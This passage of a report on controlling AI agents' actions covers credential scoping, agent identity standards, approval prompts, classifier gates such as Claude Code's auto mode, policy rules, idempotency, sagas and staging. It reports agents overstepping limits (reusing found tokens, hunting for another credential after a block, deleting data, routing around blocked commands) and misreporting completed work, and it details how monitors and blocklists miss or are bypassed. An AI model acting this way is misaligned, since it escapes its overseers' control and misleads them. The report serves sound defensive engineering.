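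Hiding a token prevents theft but does not limit what the agent can do with it. The refund agent can still use the separate process to make any call the token permits, so the token needs a narrow scope even if the model never sees it.

Issuing tokens on demand reduces the number that exist at any one time. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys, the long-lived secrets that many services still use, an "antipattern" for agent identity. These keys work for anyone who has a copy, do not show who is using them, and are hard to replace. They recommend short-lived credentials tied to a cryptographic key. In the stricter designs, the agent's software signs each request with that key, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

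An early expiry would have helped PocketOS because the agent used a token left over from an earlier job. Early expiry does much less to prevent misuse of a token issued for the current task, since a deletion that takes nine seconds can finish well before a ten-minute token expires.

### Standards for agent identity and delegation

Most of the proposed standards build on OAuth, a system that lets a user give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. The user approves a list of permissions, called scopes, and the program receives a token that grants them. By late 2026, standards bodies had produced drafts and plans for applying such systems to agents, but much of the work was unfinished.

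The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still collecting views on agent identity and authorization. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. The project's first stage would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources.

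The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract for a conference session in November. The abstract still describes the demonstration project as planned. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) offers a summary of the comments and invites more. The centre intends to publish a practice guide with worked examples.

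The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has more detailed proposals. One draft, by Kasselman and colleagues at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, combines existing standards instead of inventing a new protocol. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with a version under the group's own name. This means the group will develop the text, not that it has approved it as a standard.

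Other IETF drafts address delegation, in which a user or agent passes some of its authority to another agent. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines OAuth extensions to cover several such steps and keep evidence of the user's consent. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, aims to make delegation auditable with existing mechanisms. Kumar (2026) proposes tokens whose permissions narrow at each step, but leaves payments and spending records to other specifications, so the shop would still need its own way to enforce the 40-pound total.

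The OpenID Foundation's main contribution is OpenID Connect, which extends OAuth with a standard way to confirm a user's identity. Booth and colleagues list it among the standards their project might use. Kasselman and colleagues also draw on the foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which lets services notify one another of security events. If one service reported that an agent's account had been compromised, others could withdraw the agent's access before its tokens expired.

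Booth and colleagues explain that the Model Context Protocol mainly uses OAuth to authorize agents. With Railway's server for the protocol, for example, the user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may access. The agent's software then receives short-lived tokens, so the user doesn't need to store a token on disk. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool on a permitted project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

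### Where least privilege is hard to apply

OAuth can grant a narrow permission only if the service offers one. If the service offers only broad tokens, a developer can write a small program that holds one and forwards only certain requests. For PocketOS, such a program could have accepted requests to add or remove domains and rejected everything else. The developer would still have to keep the agent from reading the token or changing the program.

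Rashidi describes a study of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. Users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. The AgentBound system works out permissions automatically from a tool server's source code. This saves developers work, but the code doesn't show which of the tools' capabilities a particular task requires.

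Authority is harder to control when one agent asks another for help. Suppose the refund agent asks a messaging agent to write to the customer. If it passes on its payment token, the messaging agent can issue refunds too. It should instead exchange its permissions for a smaller set that covers only the message. If P₁ is the first agent's set of permissions and P₂ and P₃ are those of the next two, each must fit inside the one before:

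P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁.

This rule prevents authority from growing along the chain, but only if each agent uses the permissions it has received for the job. If the messaging agent uses its own right to email every customer, the refund agent could get it to send messages that the employee was never allowed to send, making the messaging agent a confused deputy. Rashidi describes SEAgent, a system designed to catch such cases by tracking how information flows between agents and tools.

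Sometimes nobody knows in advance which permissions a task will need. An agent looking for the cause of a software fault may have to inspect files and services the developer did not anticipate. The agent can start with limited read access and request more as needed. PORTICO, another system in Rashidi's survey, issues temporary permissions for each part of a task and withdraws them when that part ends. This stops an agent from accumulating permissions, but someone still has to decide whether to grant each one.

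Developers may grant broad access from the start, which leaves more room for side effects. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took well-meant but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1 per cent. Rashidi found no access-control paper in the survey that addressed such actions. The surveyed enforcement systems also do not address what happens if the person writing the permissions makes a mistake.

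The drawback of narrow permissions is that the agent will be refused access more often. The PocketOS agent searched for another token after a credential problem blocked its work. A developer who restricts an agent should therefore make sure it can't reach other credentials, and give it a way to report refusals and ask for the access it needs.

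## Deciding which actions may go ahead

An agent's credentials can allow calls that nobody wants, so developers need another way to control which calls go ahead. They can write instructions for the model, ask a person to approve each call, have a second model classify the calls, or enforce fixed rules with a gate outside the model.

### Written instructions

Many programming teams keep a rules file in the project folder for coding agents to read with each task. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested how much effect such a file has, and published the hypotheses and analysis code before running the experiment. Four agents worked on small programming projects: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Some runs had a 278-word rules file, some had a neutral file of about the same length, and some had neither. Dhuri switched off the agents' permission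 prompts to isolate the file's effect.

Dhuri also tested three of the agents on tasks with built-in boundaries. In one kind of task, the proper route rejected the agent's request, but an older route marked "do not use" would have worked. Other tasks included a destructive shortcut, an instruction planted in the project's files, or a made-up software package. In all but the package tasks, a gate between the agent and a mock service checked requests against a fixed list of forbidden ones, without using a model.

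Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 gated steps, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the mock service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service refused them in 3 of those runs.

These results are good evidence for the gate but weak evidence about the file. Because of a mistake in Dhuri's script, the gate was always on at these three boundaries in runs with the rules file and runs with no file, so nobody knows how often those agents would have got through without the gate. Each condition had only 15 runs at each boundary, and the difference between 3 attempts and 2 could easily be chance. Dhuri also wrote the rules, the tasks and the tests, and judged the results alone. One result hints that the file mattered. OpenCode used an access token it had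 found in the project in all five runs without a file, while no found token reached the service in the five runs with the rules file, though the gate had to block one attempt.

The file also did some harm. Codex CLI's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 per cent without the file to 67.7 per cent with it. One rule required an idempotency key, a code that lets a server recognize a repeated request, for any operation that might be retried. Another required agents to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI required keys where the task had not mentioned them, and the hidden tests, which sent no keys, failed. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported the task complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri accepts that Codex CLI's interpretation of the rules is defensible, which is a reason not to rely on every agent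 interpreting a file in the same way.

Instructions seem to work better when they state the scope of the task. Qu and colleagues tested paired prompts with and without such a statement, and Claude Code overstepped in 17.1 per cent of runs without it and in none with it. They object that the statement lets an agent check its actions against a text instead of working out the boundary. That matters for a benchmark, but a business would accept either method, provided its employees remember to write the statement.

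### Approval by a person

A harness can ask the user for approval before each call. Users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, or 97 per cent, according to its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

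A high approval rate doesn't show this by itself, because most prompts may be for harmless commands. Let *h* be the share of prompts that deserve a refusal and *c* the share of those that the user refuses. If the user never refuses a harmless call, then

approval rate = 1 − *hc*.

Telling a careful user from a careless one requires knowing which calls were dangerous, because both users can have the same approval rate. If 3 per cent of prompts deserve refusal and the user catches them all, the approval rate is 97 per cent. It is also 97 per cent if 20 per cent deserve refusal and the user catches only 15 per cent of those.

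Anthropic tested for fatigue by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. These results are much stronger evidence of fatigue than the approval rate. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer in charge of a live database might do better. Anthropic also sells the automatic system that it compared with the testers.

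Users are not equally compliant about everything. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may need correcting more often than single commands do, but they are also easier to compare with what the user wanted. A permission prompt can be made easier to judge in the same way. Suppose the refund agent's harness shows the employee this:

```
POST /refunds {"order": 1182, "amount": 40000}
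```

The payment service takes amounts in pence, so the employee is about to approve a £400 refund. A better prompt would read "Refund £400.00 on order 1182, which cost £40.00. The shop may be unable to get this money back."

Asking too often also leads people to switch the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. Without an automatic check, actions in those sessions would probably go unchecked.

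### A second model that classifies calls

Claude Code's auto mode hands most of these decisions to another model. Anthropic made it the default for several paid plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, treats a proposed call as follows:

1. Tools that cannot change anything go ahead, as do calls covered by the user's own narrow permissions. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program.
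2. File edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Every other call goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the call, the model examines it again with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision.
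5. The agent receives the reason for any block and may look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

The classifier never receives the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. It doesn't receive the tools' outputs either, which keeps out instructions planted in files and web pages. But without those outputs, the classifier can't check where a value came from. If the user asked for a refund on "the kettle order", the classifier couldn't tell whether the agent had looked up the order number, 1182, or made it up.

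In Anthropic's tests, adding a second stage to the first cut the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of real overeager actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure represents about 9 misses in 52 cases, so by a standard calculation the true rate could be from roughly 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not authorized the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic's announcement of the feature, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous.

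In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such cases with AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests for routine software operations in which the user's aim is clear but the action's target, scope or risk is not. The agent made 253 changes in response, and auto mode let through 81.0 per cent of those that went beyond what the user had authorized.

More than a third of the changes never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing files inside the project. For example, when the usual command for clearing out old build files was unavailable, agents edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect. The classifier also did badly on the 160 changes that reached it, missing 70.3 per cent of the unauthorized ones and blocking 31.9 per cent of the others.

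The miss rate depends heavily on the test:

| Test of auto mode | Cases | Harmful actions missed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | Anthropic |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | Anthropic |
| AmPermBench, all changes | 253 | 81.0% | Ji and colleagues |
| AmPermBench, only changes the classifier examined | 160 | 70.3% | Ji and colleagues |

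Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose hard cases. They ran their tests in April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. Still, an organization whose employees write vague requests should expect a higher miss rate than Anthropic reported.

Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto-mode sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto-mode sessions. This is only weak evidence for auto mode, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because another model graded the harm.

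The user's words strongly influence such a classifier. In the tests reported in *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every call when the instruction to make it was in the user's message. Auto mode's designers largely intended this, but it gives little protection to an employee who types the wrong order number. Administrators can add rules that block certain actions even when a user requests them.

Another weakness is that the text of a command may not show what it does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete old build files and rebuild a program. What it deletes depends on another file in the project, and in one of their examples it also deletes the source code. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network connection, then gives a model a short report of what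 changed. If the model rejects the command, the workspace returns to its earlier state.

Agents with no approval system caused harm in 19.7 per cent of 682 tasks. Five systems that judged only text reduced the rate to between 14.8 per cent (auto mode) and 18.8 per cent, while Caper reduced it to 6.7 per cent. Auto mode ran on an OpenAI model in this test instead of Anthropic's own, so its result reflects its design more than the product customers use.

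Wu and colleagues also built pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, in which only one version of the program did damage. Their approving model blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless versions without the report and 1.0 per cent with it. The shop could use this method for commands that change files, but not for the refund, because the payment company would not return to its earlier state.

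### Fixed rules enforced by a gate

A rule gives the same result for the same tool call every time, regardless of what led the model to propose it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. A program checks every call against the rules. If no rule allows a call, the program blocks it and returns an explanation to the agent.

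For the request to refund 40 pounds on order 1182, a policy might look like this:

```
default: block

allow read_order when
    order = 1182

allow refund when
    order = 1182
    and amount = 40.00 GBP
    and recipient = original payment method
    and refund calls already sent = 0

allow send_email when
    to = buyer's address, as it stood when the task began
    and no other recipients
    and email calls already sent = 0
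```

The notation is invented. Progent's basic rules check only a call's name and arguments, so an ordinary program would have to keep the two counts. It should count calls sent rather than confirmations received, since a confirmation can get lost. The order number and the address, like the token's scope, should not come from the model.

The gate would then decide as follows:

| Proposed call | Verdict |
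|---|---|
| Refund £40 on order 1182 | Allowed |
| Refund £400 on order 1182 | Blocked because of the amount |
| Refund £40 on order 1128 | Blocked because of the order |
| Refund £40 on order 1182 again | Blocked because of the count |
| Email the buyer and copy in the recipient of the present | Blocked because of the second recipient |
| Email the buyer and promise free delivery for life | Allowed |

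The policy allows the last call because no simple rule can list everything an email should not say. A classifier could check the text, or the shop could make the agent use a fixed template.

Writing a policy for every request takes work, so Progent has a language model write the first version from the user's request. The model then proposes changes to the policy as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The agent learns only after opening the email that it has to read other messages and post a summary on Slack. It therefore needs more permissions, but it would also need more to follow a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.

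Progent uses a solver, a program that can settle logical questions about the rules, to check whether a new policy allows anything the old one blocked. If it doesn't, the change takes effect automatically. If it does, someone has to approve the change, or an administrator can have the system refuse all such changes. A planted instruction can mislead the model into proposing a wider policy but can't put that policy into effect. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, 6 per cent of changes needed approval, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent.

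These results come from attacks, so they don't show how many mistakes the rules would stop when there is no attack. The solver compares each policy with the one before it, so an error in the first policy remains. If the model writes the wrong order number, 1128, into that policy, the gate will allow a refund to the wrong customer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also calls handwritten policies "error-prone", even though Progent offers tools for checking them.

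Lists of permitted calls are much safer than lists of forbidden ones. Rashidi describes a project that collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and used a model to look for ways around them. Between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists had gaps, depending on the kind of bypass. For example, a list that forbids `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop an agent from deleting them with a short Python program. Rashidi also describes the Open Agent Passport, which checks each call against a policy before it runs. Under a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6 per cent to zero, provided that nobody had tampered with the checking software. The agent must therefore be unable to edit the rules or the program that enforces them.

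### When every single call passes

A gate that judges one call at a time can miss harm that comes from several calls together. Suppose the shop lets the agent work through complaints without an employee. Nobody names an order in advance, so the policy has to be wider. It allows the agent to read orders, correct customers' details, give store credit of up to 50 pounds, and send emails and credit only to the address on file. A colleague has pasted a note about one customer's new email address into another customer's order by mistake. The agent then makes these calls:

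1. It reads the order. The policy allows the agent to read any order.
2. It changes the customer's email address to the one in the note. The policy allows corrections.
3. It emails the order details to the new address. The address matches the one on file.
4. It sends 50 pounds of store credit to the same address. The amount is within the limit.

A stranger now has the customer's name, home address and 50 pounds. The rule about the address on file failed to prevent this because an earlier permitted call had changed that address. The policy for order 1182 avoids the problem by using the address as it stood when the task began. Unless the gate kept a running total, it would also allow eight credits of 50 pounds to one customer, because each credit is permitted on its own.

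Rules can cover such combinations only if someone has thought of them. A classifier that receives the whole history of calls might detect one that nobody foresaw. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their approving model might miss harm split across commands that each seem harmless, and neither of their benchmarks tests for this kind of harm.

### Matching the method to the action

Rules are reliable but narrow, classifiers handle unforeseen cases but make mistakes, and people's attention runs out. It makes sense to save that attention for the calls where a mistake would cost the most:

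| Class of action | What decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Rules about which records the agent may read | Reading order 1182 |
| Exactly reversible | Rules, with a classifier for calls too varied to list | Setting a flag on an order |
| Compensable | Rules on object, amount and count, and a person above a set limit | Booking a courier who charges for cancelling |
| Irreversible, with every detail in the request | Rules that match the request exactly | The refund of £40 on order 1182 |
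| Irreversible, with any detail left open | Rules first, then a person | A refund when two orders fit the description |

An idempotent action belongs in whichever row fits its other properties. Deleting the PocketOS volume would go in the last row because nobody had asked for it. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode.

For each task, the developer's harness can then proceed as follows:

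1. Tell the model the limits, so that it wastes fewer calls on things it may not do.
2. Copy the order, amount and recipient from the request into the rules with an ordinary program.
3. Block every call that no rule allows, and return the reason.
4. Send anything the rules cannot judge, such as the wording of an email, to a classifier. If a command changes only files, run it in a sandbox first and show the classifier what changed.
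5. Ask a person about the calls that the table reserves for one, and show the effect in plain words.
6. Stop the agent after a few refusals in a row. In one of Dhuri's runs, OpenCode sent seven requests to a destructive route that the gate kept blocking.

### When to ask instead of guessing

An agent sometimes needs to ask what the user meant before it proposes a call for the user to approve. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, identify three things that a request can leave open: which action the user wants, which object it should affect, and how far the consequences may reach. They match these to the attributes that a standard access-control model uses to authorize a request. An agent that can't settle all three from the request or through read-only lookups should ask the user.

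Looking up what a request refers to is different from picking the closest match. If an employee writes "refund Mrs Patel's kettle" and she has bought one kettle, the agent can find the order and go ahead. If she has bought two, choosing the more recent order is only a guess. Anthropic gives the example of a user who said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer system and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

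A simple calculation shows when a question is worth the interruption. If *p* is the chance that the guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

*pL* > *c*.

Suppose a wrong refund loses 40 pounds and a question takes 50 pence of the employee's time. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 1.25 per cent. If the agent is only setting a flag, and correcting a wrong one costs 20 pence, asking is never worthwhile, so the agent can set the flag and mention it in its report. But an agent that guesses badly may also misjudge how likely it is to be wrong. For irreversible actions, it is safer for the agent to ask whenever it is unsure which object to act on, without relying on an estimate.

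Developers can't count on the model to decide by itself which actions may go ahead. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents mostly guessed, and signs that a mistake would have wide consequences barely made them less willing to act. Written rules may not help either. In Dhuri's tasks with a destructive shortcut, agents asked for confirmation in 11 of 15 runs without a rules file and in 8 of 15 with one, though the sample is small. The framework the model runs in seems to matter more, since Qu and colleagues found that the same model overstepped far less often in one that stops to ask the user.

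The refund agent's harness could therefore make the agent ask the employee whenever the order number comes from a search with more than one result. The question should list the matching orders: "Mrs Patel bought a kettle on 12 September (order 1128) and another on 3 October (order 1182). Which one should I refund?" If the agent only asked "May I proceed?", the employee would probably say yes by reflex, as with any other prompt. If nobody is there to answer, the agent can leave that refund for the morning and carry on with the orders that are clear.

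## Carrying out, retrying and undoing actions

A call that passes every rule can still go wrong after the harness has sent it. The reply may get lost, so nobody knows whether the call worked. A later step may fail and leave the job half done. The agent may have relied on information that has since changed, or another agent may be changing the same record. These faults can happen even when the model makes good decisions, so most remedies are in the harness and the services it calls.

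### Lost replies

Suppose the harness sends the payment service a request to refund 40 pounds on order 1182 and gets no reply for 30 seconds. The missing reply doesn't show whether the request never arrived or the service paid the refund and the confirmation was lost. Sending the request again could refund the customer 80 pounds, but giving up could leave them with nothing.

An idempotency key solves this problem if the service supports it:

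1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a unique key for this refund, saves it, and sends it with the request.
2. The payment service finds no record of the key, so it pays 40 pounds and stores the key with the result.
3. The confirmation gets lost.
4. The harness sends the same request again with the same key.
5. The service recognizes the key, pays nothing, and returns the stored result of the first call.

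The customer has received one 40-pound refund, and the agent has confirmation of it. The 40-pound limit on the agent's token would also have stopped a second payment, but the agent would then have received a refusal and might have told the customer that the refund had failed.

The gate's rules have to allow for such retries. The policy for order 1182 permits a refund only if no refund call has already gone out, so it would block step 4. If the gate counts distinct keys instead of calls, it will allow a repeat with the same key and still block a second refund with a new key.

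The harness should create the key, since a model might write a different one the second time. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives this formula:

key = hash(agent, action type, payload, time bucket).

A hash function turns its input into a short code, and the same input always gives the same code. The payload is the content of the request, and the time bucket is a period such as ten minutes. If the harness recalculated the key for each attempt, a retry just after the period ended would have a new key, and the customer would get 80 pounds. Saving the first key avoids that. The formula can also merge two separate but identical actions, such as two 5-pound credits to one customer within the same ten minutes. A key built from the employee's request number and the step within that request would be safer for the shop.

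If a service doesn't accept keys, the harness can check whether the refund exists and retry only if there is no refund. This is less reliable because the first request may still be waiting in a queue. The check then finds no refund, the harness retries, and both requests go through.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) reports how often agents repeated a change after its confirmation was lost. Frontier models instructed to act exactly once repeated the change in 0.5 per cent of episodes, because they checked before retrying. Weaker models repeated it in 18 per cent. Software that automatically resent requests without involving the model cut the share of episodes in which the change happened exactly once from 72 to 50 per cent.

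Keys made the largest difference. When some changes had no key, even a program that could see requests in transit achieved only 87 per cent, because a request without a key may be delivered twice whatever the client does. A guard program that attached a key to every change achieved 99 per cent. In 90 per cent of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete, so the shop could not rely on it to mention a second payment.

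### Half-finished work

A key protects one call at a time. Suppose the harness has to pay the refund, mark the order "refunded" in the shop's database and email the customer, but its computer crashes just after the payment. The database still doesn't show the refund, so an employee who opens the order the next day may refund it again under a new key.

Databases use transactions to keep a crash from leaving a task half done. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If the payment, the order and the email were all entries in one database, they could be grouped in a transaction, and the database would undo the payment if a crash prevented the other two.

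But the payment company and the email provider keep their own records. A transaction across separate services needs a shared protocol, in which each service first reserves what it needs and guarantees that it can finish. A coordinator then tells them all to go ahead or cancel. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary web services, mail servers and file systems don't offer this. Service providers have reason not to, because after giving the guarantee, a service must keep the money or the seat reserved while it waits for a coordinator that may have crashed.

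### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a substitute in 1987, called a saga. It divides a long transaction into smaller steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If step *k* fails, the program runs the compensations for the earlier steps in reverse order:

C*ₖ*₋₁, C*ₖ*₋₂, …, C₁.

An agent undoes its actions in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If it creates a return label and then books a courier to collect the parcel, it should cancel the courier before the label.

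The refund could be a saga with three steps:

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| 1. Mark the order "refund in progress" | Restore the earlier status |
| 2. Pay 40 pounds, with a key | Ask the customer to return the money |
| 3. Email the customer | None |

If the payment service rejects the refund, the harness restores the order's status, and the customer never hears about the failed attempt. If the harness had sent the email first, it would have told the customer about a payment that never arrived. If the email fails after the payment succeeds, the harness should retry the email instead of reversing the payment, since the employee wanted the refund. It makes sense to put the steps that are easy to undo before the payment and make sure every later step is safe to retry.

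The harness must record its progress somewhere that survives a crash so that it can determine which compensations to run. Ordinary workflow software such as AWS Step Functions and Camunda supports sagas, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026).

Kang and colleagues describe two systems that adapt the idea for language-model agents. SagaLLM has a model write the compensating actions when it plans the work. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions, and a separate undo agent can reverse them if a measure of the problem's severity triggers an abort.

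The evidence for these adaptations is mixed. Kang and colleagues tested a version of SagaLLM's method alongside their own reversibility gate. Compared with an agent that had neither, average task reward rose in seven of the eighteen model-domain combinations. It rose for four of the six models on airline tasks and fell for five of the six in retail. But reward doesn't measure how much damage the compensations repaired. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) compares a competing system with SagaLLM, but SagaLLM's published code had to be changed to get it to run, so the comparison is partly with a reconstruction.

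### Why compensation can cause trouble

A compensating action can have side effects of its own. If the shop takes 40 pounds back from a customer's account, the withdrawal may leave the customer overdrawn. The reply to a compensating action can also get lost, so the action needs its own key.

A compensating action needs permission too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* proposes that a rule authorizing an action also authorizes its compensation if the condition for the action later stops being true. This is convenient for unsetting a flag, but in the refund example it would let an agent that may pay customers also take money from them, which the shop might prefer to leave to an employee. The same design requires explicit authorization for any action that cannot be compensated for.

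By the time the harness runs a compensation, other people may have acted on the result of the original action. For example, a colleague who saw "refund in progress" may have cancelled the customer's replacement kettle, and restoring the order's earlier status would not reverse that cancellation. If the colleague had also changed the status to "closed", restoring the old value would erase that change. A well-designed harness would therefore first check that the status still has the value it set, and ask a person if it doesn't.

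A service can make an action easier to undo by delaying its permanent part, as Railway now does by keeping deleted volumes for 48 hours. Few services do this for payments or email, so a developer may have to add the delay on the agent's side.

### Cordon: checking the whole task before release

Staging means holding an action's effects back until a program has checked the whole task. (The term has nothing to do with the staging environment at PocketOS.) Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that stages effects as follows:

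1. It assigns every tool call to a transaction that covers the whole task. If a tool can't describe its effects, Cordon rejects the call or records that it fell outside the system's protection.
2. It makes changes to files in a shadow copy of the workspace. The agent's later reads use this copy, so the agent can build on its own changes while the real files stay as they were.
3. It places messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox, each with its destination, its contents and an idempotency key.
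4. It records which results came from which earlier ones. A summary of a log file, for example, remains linked to the log.
5. When the agent has finished, Cordon checks all the changes and messages together against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the organization's policy.
6. If they pass, it copies the approved changes to the real files and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

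In the main example given for Cordon, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message for colleagues. Each tool call looks reasonable by itself, but Cordon can trace the message back to the logs and stop it before anyone receives it.

Staging could also have prevented the shop's store-credit mistake, in which each of four calls complied with the policy. The new email address, the order details and the credit would have waited together in one transaction. If someone had written a rule against sending anything to an address changed during the same task, that rule would then have blocked them.

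After a crash, Cordon keeps unsent messages in the outbox. It resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. If the crash interrupted a command, a person has to review what happened.

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that lead to harm, such as a routine cleanup that deletes a large number of files. The workflows cover programming, office work, customer support and other fields. A plain agent let the harmful effect through in all 45. Imitations of existing defences, such as checks on single calls and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45.

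That result shows that Cordon enforces its own rules, but it is little evidence of how Cordon handles mistakes those rules don't cover, because the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk it checks for. They also ran harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks to see whether Cordon prevented the agent from completing them. On one benchmark, the agent completed 90.0 per cent of the tasks with Cordon and 87.5 per cent without it. On the other, it completed 100 per cent either way.

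The cost in time depends on what happens to risky actions:

| On the 45 risky workflows | Average time | Approval events |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 25.55 s | 0 |
| Cordon, every request approved | 31.35 s | 45 |
| Cordon, some approved and some rejected | 31.12 s | 40 |
| Cordon, risky actions rejected | 23.64 s | 36 |

The paper's headline claim is that Cordon reduces task time by about a quarter, but this excludes time spent waiting for approval. With that time included, approving everything makes tasks 22.7 per cent slower. Rejecting risky actions saves time partly because it ends the run early. The tests involved only one approval per task, but the workflows were all risky, so the results don't show how often Cordon would interrupt people during ordinary work.

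Cordon was also better at undoing changes than git, which many developers would use for this. In 15 trials with scripted mistakes, Cordon restored the workspace in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the work could continue every time. Git's basic restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the work could not continue in any trial. With an added command to delete leftover files, the work could continue in 12 of the 15 trials, but git still failed where the agent had changed a file's permissions.

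### Several agents at once

The world may change while staged effects wait to be applied. As with a dry run, a colleague may refund the order after the agent has read it. The agent then relies on an outdated value, which programmers call a stale read. *Position* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, warns that a model's long thinking time makes such errors more likely.

Two agents can also overwrite each other's work. Suppose both read an order's notes, and one adds "customer prefers email" while the other adds "parcel damaged". If each saves the whole text, the second save deletes the first agent's line, which is called a lost update. In a test in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to the same entry and silently overwrote one another in all 20 trials.

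A service can prevent both problems with a conditional write. The order has a version number that goes up with every change, and the agent sends the number it read:

```
add note to order 1182, only if version = 17
```

If another agent has already changed the order to version 18, the service rejects the request, and the agent that sent it has to read the order again. The payment company can't check the order's version because it doesn't hold the shop's orders. The shop could have the agent claim the order first, by changing its status to "refund in progress" with a conditional write. Only one agent's write can succeed, and only that agent goes on to the payment.

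*CoAgent* (2026) describes three common ways to avoid conflicts between agents. Developers can run one agent at a time, which is slow. They can give each agent separate things to change, if they know in advance what each will need. Or they can give each agent its own copy and merge the copies at the end. The aim is usually serializability, meaning the result is the same as if the agents had worked one after another in some order.

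*CoAgent* proposes letting the model decide which conflicts matter. If another agent has only added a line to a log, the first agent can carry on. If a value it relied on has changed, it repeats only the actions that depended on that value. This saves work, but only works if the model correctly identifies those actions. A strict version check is safer for payments, because repeating a lookup does much less harm than paying twice.

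### Atomix: deciding when effects may leave

Atomix combines staging with protection against conflicts. It gives each transaction a number and handles it in these steps:

1. It records what the transaction reads, along with the version of each item, and what the transaction may change.
2. It carries out reversible actions immediately. It holds irreversible ones, such as emails, and tells the agent that they are in a queue.
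3. When every call has returned, the software that coordinates the agents seals the transaction. Atomix then accepts no further reads or changes in it.
4. It waits until all earlier transactions that touch the same things have finished.
5. It checks whether anything the transaction read has changed since. If so, it cancels the transaction and schedules another attempt.
6. If nothing has changed, it commits the transaction and releases the held actions. If it cancels instead, it discards the held actions and runs compensations for the others in reverse order.

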